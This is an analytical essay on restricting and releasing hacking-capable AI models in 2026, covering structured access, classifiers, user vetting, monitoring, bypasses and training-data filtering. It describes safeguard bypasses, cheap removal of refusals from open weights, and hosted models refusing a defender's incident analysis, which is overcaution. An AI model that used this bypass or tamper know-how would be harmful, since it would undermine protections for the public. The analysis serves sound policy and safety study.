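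David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a breach was almost inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also took it as a sign that China had already gained access to the model. No public evidence supports this, but a state would have had more skill than the group and more reason to stay hidden.

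### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI limited the release of a similar model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 partners. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reports that the government approved each partner individually, and calls this the first such release by an American AI company. An executive order of 2 June had asked developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing models with advanced hacking abilities. Compliance was voluntary, but about two weeks before Sol's preview the government had made Anthropic take two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after someone reportedly got around their safeguards.

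In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of government process "the long-term default", arguing that the process kept the best tools from ordinary users, companies, foreign partners and people who defend computer systems. OpenAI cooperated because it thought this was the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI's objection is about who chooses the recipients as well as how many there are. When Anthropic chose its partners, a company it rejected could hope to buy a similar model from a competitor. A government that approves every customer of every leading developer could remove that option. But a government may know more about which water companies or hospitals are vulnerable, and it has no product to sell.

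The preview lasted 13 days, until OpenAI began releasing Sol to everyone on 9 July after the government approved it (Quartz, 2026). Thirteen days is slightly less than the average time Anthropic gave for patching one serious flaw, so the preview can't have given defenders much of a head start. It mainly gave federal agencies time to evaluate the model and OpenAI time to test its safeguards with real users.

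### How long did the advantage last?

Sol's general release ended the clear advantage that Anthropic's partners had over other customers. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on known browser flaws, while producing about a third as much text. But when OpenAI tested Sol on Chromium and Firefox, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not complete a working attack on its own. Anyone trying to misuse Sol also had to get past its safeguards, so its release did not give criminals everything that Mythos Preview had given defenders.

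| Date in 2026 | Event | Time since Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Sol goes to about 20 partners | 80 days |
| 9 July | Sol's general release begins | 93 days |
| Late August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 | Nearly 5 months |
| November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 7 months |

Open-weight models caught up between late August and November, depending on what counts as similar ability. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits but trailed the leading closed models on other tests, while the later Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Many of Anthropic's partners had started using Mythos Preview several weeks before its announcement, so their actual head start was a little longer.

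Some observers thought open models had weakened the case for restriction even earlier. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that free models had already become "extremely useful" for running attacks. It cited an independent test in which the open model Kimi 2.5 did about as well on structured security tasks as closed models released one to two months earlier. But Kimi 2.5 was worse at finding and exploiting flaws, the abilities that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

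On 2 June Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models within six to 12 months. OpenAI released Sol to the public less than six weeks later. One public release is enough to end an exclusive advantage, though it doesn't refute the forecast, which was about many companies. Landolt and colleagues had calculated that the best early-access period for Mythos Preview was 168 days, and both Sol and GLM-5.3 came out before that period ended.

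### The attacks of autumn 2026

For several months after April, software makers issued far more patches without a matching rise in attacks. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that patching was at record rates in September. In early November, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that large companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that Linux developers had patched more than a thousand in a month. Officials had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, but Horne warned that one might come (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

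Three weeks later, the agency's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) reported a different trend, a marked rise since September in attacks that use AI agents. According to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), attackers were using software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. The most prominent program, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-backed groups were using it. Such a program directs an AI model to search a target's systems exhaustively, learn from its failures and keep trying, and it works faster and more cheaply than a human attacker.

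These attackers used cheap open models, or commercial ones they accessed through illegal resellers. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new. A forgotten password key or an unprotected database connection might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an AI agent can find it in minutes. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks. The agents also generate a lot of conspicuous activity, so defenders can detect them easily, though future versions may be stealthier.

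The two reports from November are compatible, because attackers could break in more often by using old weaknesses while making little use of the flaws that AI had recently uncovered. Project Glasswing was mainly an effort to find and patch flaws in widely used software. Patching Firefox, for example, does not stop an attacker from using a password key that someone left on a public website.

The rise therefore does not prove that the restriction failed. The attackers did not need Mythos Preview, and the NCSC did not say that any of them had it. The rise began soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the NCSC did not name the models that attackers used, and new attack software could have caused the increase even with older models. The absence of new flaws does not prove that the restriction worked, either. Withholding may have kept the best tool from attackers, but they may also not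 have needed it because the old weaknesses were still there.

The attacks show that restricting one company's model leaves attackers with other options. They also suggest that defenders needed more help with routine security than with finding obscure flaws. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that private security companies, like the UK cyber agency, were following the rise in AI-assisted hacks. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, reports that some security firms were turning away new clients because they could not keep up, although not all firms described the same strain. A better model would not quickly solve a shortage of people to respond to attacks.

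### Publicity, favouritism and time to patch

The security expert Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, complained that almost none of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic wanted people to trust it without seeing the details. Sam Altman, chief executive of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Two months later, OpenAI restricted a model for similar reasons, though at the government's request.

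Schneier was right about the patches, and Anthropic's later figures are only slightly better. His claim about the model's ability is harder to accept in full. Anthropic itself wrote that many public models could already find large numbers of flaws, but Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. It may have had a larger advantage in exploiting flaws than in finding them. If so, withholding it made more sense than Schneier acknowledged, because an attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one.

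The secrecy is also partly justified, because publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and the hashes will let readers check Anthropic's descriptions later. But Anthropic could have published more totals without that risk, such as how many flaws its partners had fixed and how many users had installed the patches. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body might eventually run such work. Choosing partners and reporting results would then depend less on a company that sells the model.

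The criticism that Anthropic favoured large companies also has some merit. Ten of the 11 named partners were large companies, and several compete with smaller firms that had to wait. After the free credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for Sol. Anthropic argues that it had to start with the software most people depend on. This is reasonable for a short period, because Microsoft or the Linux developers can protect far more people with one patch than a small company can. The argument weakens as the months pass and the remaining problem is installing patches, which every organisation has to do for itself.

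The best argument for the restriction is that it gave defenders time to fix flaws, and they used it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, and maintainers had patched the OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux flaws before Anthropic described them publicly. If Anthropic had released the model in April without effective safeguards, attackers could have searched the same programs at the same time. Some of the patches might have come anyway, because other models were also finding flaws, and nobody can say how many attacks the rest prevented. By November, maintainers still had 4,458 reports with no known patch, and anyone with enough computing power could run an open model of comparable ability.

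## How do developers give access without handing over the model?

Shevlane proposed structured access as an alternative to selective disclosure. It lets people use a model that usually stays on the developer's servers. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners and Claude Fable 5, with more safeguards, for everyone. The safeguards did well in tests, but they also block legitimate work, and researchers soon found a narrow way around them. Access now depends on what the developer, and sometimes a government, decides.

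### The tool and the file

A file of weights is both information and a tool. People can read, copy and share it, and on a suitable computer they can use it to write an essay or sort social media posts. Selective disclosure controls only the information. Shevlane wanted to separate the two, so that people could use the tool without getting the information needed to recreate it. He compared this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. Companies that make DNA to order work in a similar way: customers receive the DNA, while the company keeps the machine and checks each order.

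Structured access needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, determines who may use the model, for what purpose and how much. A developer can build use controls into the model or into the procedure for getting access. For example, to prevent people from using a language model for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medical texts from the training data or turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. The second option leaves the model's medical knowledge available for other purposes.

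OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 were an early example. OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as picking out keywords, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. It also preferred products with a narrow purpose, so a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably have been acceptable, but an open-ended one would not.

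Hosting a model gives the developer much of the control over modification and reproduction, because users have no copy of it. The developer can also limit the number of queries, which slows distillation, and can review a customer's fine-tuning plans before carrying them out.

| Weakness of selective disclosure | What a developer can do with hosted access | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The same files serve good and harmful uses | Judge each user and each request | Good and harmful requests may look the same |
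| Nobody can foresee every use | Monitor use and change the rules | Some misuse looks ordinary |
| The developer cannot take files back | Close an account or withdraw the model | Legitimate users lose access too |
| Recipients can pass files on | Give users a login but no file | People can lend or steal accounts |
| Recipients can retrain the model | Refuse or vet changes | Rivals can train their own model on the answers |

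Hosted access lets a developer judge uses as people request them, considering who is asking, what they want and what they have asked for before. Publishing the weights means making one decision for everybody. Hosting does not make harmful uses easier to distinguish from good ones, but it lets the developer try later and with more information.

Shevlane thought developers could build some of these controls into software that runs on the user's computer, but expected this to be difficult. This approach may still be necessary where an internet connection is unreliable, as in a self-driving car.

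### One model in two forms

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and stop the model from answering. They cover hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user receives a notice. Anthropic gave the partners in Project Glasswing access to Mythos 5 without the hacking restrictions. It also planned to let some biology researchers use the model without the biology and chemistry restrictions, but with the hacking restrictions.

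The classifiers were deliberately strict. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), published three weeks later, describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifiers block even though they are probably harmless. With this margin, a classifier that makes a small mistake is more likely to let through a harmless request than a dangerous one. According to Anthropic, the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

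Anthropic reported at launch that the classifiers affected less than 5% of sessions. Many of those sessions may still have been harmless. For example, if one session in 1,000 involves attempted misuse, and the classifiers catch every such session but flag 5% of all sessions, then 49 of every 50 flagged sessions are harmless.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It broadened its restrictions after testing whether its new models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The models did better than specialised protein models. The same skill might help someone design a dangerous virus, so Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. This divides the model's abilities by subject, as Roland and colleagues did with their removable modules,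 and it has the same drawback for researchers who need the restricted subject.

Because Anthropic kept the model on its servers, it has since been able to adjust the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, an update to Fable 5 substantially reduced how many harmless biology questions the classifiers blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports further changes in September with Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on 9 November and are again a single model, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. For most applications, Opus 4.8 now answers the security questions that Fable's classifiers flag, and the newer Opus 5 answers the flagged biology questions.

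### Weaker answers on building AI

Anthropic briefly had a policy of secretly weakening Fable 5's answers on building advanced AI, including work such as designing the systems that train large models or the chips that run them. It planned to do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a slightly retrained version. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called the policy "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*.

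Under the revised policy, Fable 5 would refuse such requests or pass them to a weaker model, and would tell the user either way. *Behold Mythos!* objects that Anthropic was still making it harder for customers to build products that might compete with its own, and compares this to Microsoft banning people from using Windows to write rival software.

The dispute exposes a weakness of hosted access. A person who downloads weights can run the same file again and compare the results, but a customer of a hosted model can't see whether the provider has changed it. The customer also has to trust the provider's account of what the safeguards do. A rule that limits misuse may also protect the provider's business.

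### Vetting the users

Because a classifier's only input is the request, Anthropic also checks who is asking. In October, it added three levels of access to its programme for security workers. The details below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
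| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

An individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation that wants Red Team Access must carry out background checks, control its employees' devices and limit their outgoing network connections. It must also provide evidence of its work, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Every level bans extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline.

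Approval covers work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for its customers. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its rules.

These controls make it harder to share access, but outsiders may still gain access, as they did with Mythos Preview in April. Shorter-lived keys and stronger login checks reduce this risk, though organisations themselves confirm that some of these measures are in place.

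OpenAI has a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Liu, who enrolled in it before applying to Anthropic's (*Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). A benchmark table published by Anthropic includes an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber, which suggests that OpenAI also has a separate version for security work. OpenAI had made GPT-5.6 Sol generally available after a 13-day preview, while Anthropic never did so with Mythos Preview.

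### Giving people the result

A developer can also run the model for a user and share only the result. Shevlane mentions an early case from 2020, when DeepMind gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions about the proteins of the COVID-19 virus without letting them use the model.

Anthropic adopted this approach for security work in August 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a service that uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code. The customer receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, and a person must approve every repair. Security companies are also building Mythos 5 into their own products, whose customers may receive a patch or a warning but cannot ask the model to write an exploit.

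This service comes closer than anything else to the sweet spot that Shevlane said selective disclosure lacks, because a patch is much more useful for defence than for attack. But a detailed description of an unrepaired flaw also helps an attacker, so the service is meant only for code that the customer owns. That limit is hard to apply to open-source software, because thousands of organisations use the same code and an attacker can download it too.

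### Monitoring and privacy

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of the same forbidden question in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a chance p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n versions succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer notices the pattern and closes the account after 20 attempts, that chance is about 10%.

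To look for such patterns, Anthropic began keeping all requests to Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability, along with the answers, for 30 days. It already kept consumers' conversations, so the change affected business customers whose contracts had let them use Claude without any storage. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, employees cannot read the stored conversations by default. A small group of reviewers can read them in some cases, such as when an automated system flags possible harm, and Anthropic records each access in a log the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic does not train models on this data. It deletes the data after 30 days unless the system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

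Many businesses have good reasons to avoid such storage. A hospital, for example, has a duty to protect its patients' records. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) proposed a compromise in which customers would keep the data in cloud storage they control, and automated monitoring would check it there. The system was not yet generally available in early December. Until it is, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data stored.

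Under this temporary exemption, classifiers can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can go back through a month of requests to find a slow or scattered attack. Even a trusted customer's account can be misused, and Anthropic has seen attackers misuse AI models with login details stolen from business customers.

### Getting around the safeguards

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that no developer can currently make a model's safeguards fully resistant to bypasses. It aims to make bypasses either narrow, so that each unlocks only one kind of behaviour, or so hard to find that monitoring catches the attacker first. A universal bypass would be a greater threat because it would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Outside testers found none in more than 1,000 hours before the launch, but Anthropic acknowledged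 that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

Within three days of the launch, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a narrow bypass. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models and reported that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new, but this account comes from Anthropic, which was embarrassed by the bypass.

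The government ordered Anthropic on 12 June to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

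Nobody could have withdrawn published weights in this way. But the withdrawal also cut off legitimate users for nearly three weeks because of a bypass that Anthropic considered minor. Anthropic and several partners have since begun drafting a common scale for rating bypasses by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work an attacker must do to use them, and how easy they are to find. The first criterion is a form of marginal risk, and the Amazon researchers' bypass would probably have scored low on it.

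### When the safeguards stop a defender

Safeguards can also hinder defenders. In July, an AI agent entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, stole login details and moved through several groups of computers over a weekend. When Hugging Face tried to use hosted models to analyse the records of the attack, Anthropic's Opus and Fable refused much of the work, according to Fortune (2026).

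The safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers when someone submitted the attack commands in the records. Using the open-weight GLM-5.2, staff finished in hours what would usually have taken days, and the stolen login details stayed inside the company. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advises other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but adds that the company's experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that its own models had driven the attack, including one it had not yet released. Withholding that model from the public therefore did not prevent the harm.

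Vetting might have helped Hugging Face, since Defense Access now covers this kind of work. But a two-day wait for approval is too long during an attack that lasts a weekend, so organisations need to apply in advance. Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into refusals, so a defender who can't risk that needs a model whose answers nobody else can block.

### Who decides?

Hosted controls work because developers can refuse people access, and that power is also the main objection to them. Shevlane acknowledges that structured access appears to centralise power with AI developers, who may have a commercial interest in their decisions and may not have to justify them to anyone. Commey adds that it may exclude people who cannot pay or do not qualify, and may let the provider see what users write.

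An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says an organisation might not get access if its main business isn't defence or if Anthropic can't confirm what it does. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force the organisation to share its access, and takes more care with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they also mean that Anthropic could turn away a well-run security team because of the country it works in.

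Shevlane replies that open release distributes less power than people assume. He borrows a distinction from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld between a freedom, which lets people act as they like, and a power, which lets them change what others may do. Open weights give everyone the freedom to use a model but no power over how others use it. Someone whose classmates make fake sexual images of her can download the same image generator, but that does not stop them. People use "democratisation" to mean both wide use and shared control, yet open release can undermine shared control because no community can enforce its rules on private copies.

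He also doubts that wide access mainly helps the weak. If handcuffs were on sale everywhere, the police would still benefit most, because the law allows them to make arrests. Likewise, an employee can't demand to use AI surveillance software on the boss. But a company that hosts a model can refuse to serve a government that wants it for political repression.

This is a good answer to the claim that open release gives people collective control over AI, but a weaker defence of hosted access, which gives users neither the freedom nor the power unless somebody makes the company share its decision-making. Shevlane accepts this and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law forbids shops from selling alcohol to children. He also proposes a central platform that would host models from many developers and make consistent decisions about access. Smaller laboratories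 that can't afford their own hosting could use it too.

The June 2026 order suggests that government involvement alone is not enough. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail and that officials had given it only verbal evidence. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in law. Even a fair process would not replace the freedom Hugging Face used when it turned to GLM-5.2, because a defender in an emergency may not have time to ask for permission.

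### What outside researchers can see

Researchers who study how a model works need more than its answers. Shevlane proposed two ways to give them more access without publishing the weights. A researcher could write a program that analyses the model, and the developer could run it and send back the results. Or the developer could give trusted researchers deeper access if they promised not to reveal anything that would help others rebuild the model. Governments could also require developers to provide a minimum level of access. It was an open question how much researchers could examine without learning to reproduce the model.

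Anthropic's programmes mostly offer more limited access, to a model that refuses fewer requests. Independent security researchers can apply for Defense Access, but the levels that allow exploit writing are open only to people who work for an organisation. Independent researchers can also report bypasses of Fable's safeguards through a programme that Anthropic set up in June. Biologists apply through a separate life sciences programme.

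Government testers get more access than university researchers. Anthropic has promised designated US agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with computing power and staff to help with the tests. University groups still need a model with public weights if they want to examine the weights directly or retrain the model without asking its developer.

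## What can developers do if they release the weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can make the model less useful for some kinds of misuse, but it has to do nearly all of this before the release. The most durable measure so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked well for specialised biological knowledge in fairly small models, but it did much less to limit hacking in Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Safeguards added after a model has learned something dangerous rarely survive a serious attempt to remove them. Developers can also measure how dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, and then delay or restrict the release.

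### What release gives up

Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor, repair or withdraw other people's copies. It can publish a corrected version, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the old one.

Removing a model's trained refusals is cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. Other researchers needed only about a hundred examples. Users can weaken refusals by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. A developer can publish a separate filter that screens requests and answers, but anyone running the model can leave it out.

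The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, sorts the people who might misuse open weights into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks;
- skilled developers, who can retrain or edit a model on a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it;
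- well-resourced actors, whose data, money and computing power rival those of the original developer.

A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Safeguards therefore have to withstand the most capable people willing to share an altered copy.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, since a model cannot output facts it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing texts about dangerous biology would keep that knowledge out of a model even if someone later tried to teach it the subject.

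Their filter has two steps. A program first searches every document for terms on a list, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. About 92% of the documents passed this step. A small language model then separates dangerous material from ordinary biology in the rest. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. For most of the training data, the researchers skipped the second step and removed every document with two or more listed terms, because they preferred losing some harmless documents to keeping dangerous ones.

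Researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the training data. They then asked the models harmless questions that required knowledge close to that needed for a biological weapon. On the standard multiple-choice test, a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, so the researchers also used a version that did not show the choices side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

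The researchers then trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted this better than models with other safeguards, which earlier attacks had usually undone within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles undid the best of the other safeguards but gave the filtered models none of the missing knowledge. The other safeguards suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, while a filtered model has to learn it from scratch.

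The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors and used roughly 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. A well-funded group could train for much longer. The tests also measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone needs to make a weapon, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that a user gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Adding another safeguard made the models worse at using such abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied documents. The researchers note that someone who can find the documents could read them without a model. Even so, a model might help a novice who has the documents but cannot understand them.

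A filter has to remove nearly everything on a subject, because the internet repeats most facts many times. If n documents contain a fact, and the filter removes each one with probability f, independently of the others, the chance that none is left is

fⁿ.

If a fact appears in 20 documents, a filter that catches 99% of such documents removes the fact completely 82% of the time, while a filter that catches half of them almost never does.

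OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss, an open-weight model it released in August 2025, fits this pattern. OpenAI filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. The two did about equally well on biology tests, so the halving had no marked effect.

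### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to filter hacking ability out of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training in the later stages. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It removed both before the open release but kept the general programming tasks.

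Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test based on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including Linux. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to write an exploit that would let it run any code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for all four models.

| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
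|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the security data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. With that data included, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57.2 points, so removing it prevented only about a sixth of the improvement.

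General programming skill probably explains most of the rest. To find a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code and work out what happens when the program receives unexpected input. To exploit the flaw, it has to write a program, run it, see why it failed and try again. Ordinary programming tasks, such as debugging, require the same skills. Moonshot could not have removed these skills without making the model worse at programming. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which could already write some exploits, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a developer filtered out security material from the beginning.

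AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5 and independently confirmed that the released model is still good at hacking. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks. Moonshot did not publish the unfiltered version, so outsiders cannot check how much hacking ability the filtering removed.

Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). That frontier includes closed models, so a developer can follow this rule and still give the public an ability that only vetted users of a closed model had before. On Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro scored below an existing open model after the removal, and would have scored above it otherwise. But AISI's tests of longer attacks suggest that K3.1 Pro still went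 beyond earlier open models.

### When can filtering separate good uses from harmful ones?

Filtering is a form of selective disclosure because the developer publishes the weights but keeps some knowledge out of them. Shevlane objected to selective disclosure because the same information serves good and harmful uses. This objection does not apply to filtering when a harmful use depends on knowledge that most good uses do not need.

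Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses comes close to meeting this condition. It consists largely of specific facts that most users never need, found in documents that a filter can recognise. Hacking does not meet the condition, because a model can derive much of the knowledge needed for hacking from its general understanding of programs.

Filtering also has to be harder to undo than Microsoft's withholding of DialoGPT's decoder was. To restore filtered knowledge, someone has to collect the right texts and retrain the model, without knowing how much training will be enough. The protection is weaker if the texts are easy to find, because the user can paste them into a request.

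The objection still applies to specialists such as vaccine researchers, as it did with the removable modules that Roland and colleagues tested. Specialists can give a filtered model the relevant papers, but so can anyone who has the papers and wants to misuse the model. Control therefore depends partly on access to the documents, which helps only if the most dangerous ones are hard to get. For hosted models, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users a model that can consult a database of sensitive material. A developer could publish a filtered model for everyone and host a version with access to the database for specialists.

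### Training against tampering

Some developers can't filter the training data, perhaps because they have already trained the model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to change a finished model so that others can't easily restore its dangerous abilities. Ideally, restoring them would cost nearly as much as training a new model.

Developers can try to make the model forget a subject, a method called unlearning. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material but leaves it unchanged for harmless material. Some researchers also simulate attacks during training so that the model learns to resist them.

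These methods often work well against people who only type requests but have a poor record against people who change the weights. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. It concludes that unlearning has mostly hidden dangerous knowledge rather than removed it. Developers who test a safeguard against only a few attacks can also overestimate how long it will last, because someone trying to misuse the model can try other attacks.

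Tamper resistance may still be useful alongside filtering. When O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, the models resisted some attacks better than with either method alone. The researchers also tried to strengthen a filtered model by training it on false information about dangerous biology. This did not help much and often raised the model's scores on the tests, perhaps because even false documents familiarised it with the subject.

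Encryption or special hardware could also prevent a model from running without authorisation, but nobody has yet shown that this works for the largest models.

### Testing the model that a misuser would have

If users can remove a model's safeguards, a developer needs to know what the model can do without them. Testing the released version may reveal little about this. On questions about making biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and improved its biology skills, it did better than human experts.

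Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI made this altered version, which the company did not publish, to estimate the worst someone could do with gpt-oss. They imagined an adversary with technical skill, good data and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's training methods to remove the refusals, then trained separate versions to be as good as possible at biology and at hacking.

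OpenAI trained the biology version to search the web and trained it on specialised datasets, including laboratory instructions into which the company had inserted errors for the model to find. The model improved considerably but remained worse than experts at correcting such instructions. It scored below o3, one of OpenAI's best closed models at the time, on most of the company's own tests. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it roughly matched o3 and scored three to five points higher than an open DeepSeek model that could also search the web.

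Training the model to hack achieved much less. It practised on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its scores on professional-level puzzles hardly changed. It could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. It usually failed for general reasons, such as misjudging how long a command would take or giving up too soon, and training on security puzzles did not fix these problems. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional ones. Someone searching open-source code on a private machine could make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live network would probably be noticed.

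OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions behind the decision to release:

1. Could an adversary fine-tune the model until it reached OpenAI's "High" level of danger in biology and chemistry or in hacking? In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help to create known threats.
2. Would the release significantly advance what open models can do in biology?

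OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that the model did not reach the High level. Another open model already did about as well on most of the biology tests. OpenAI therefore released the weights.

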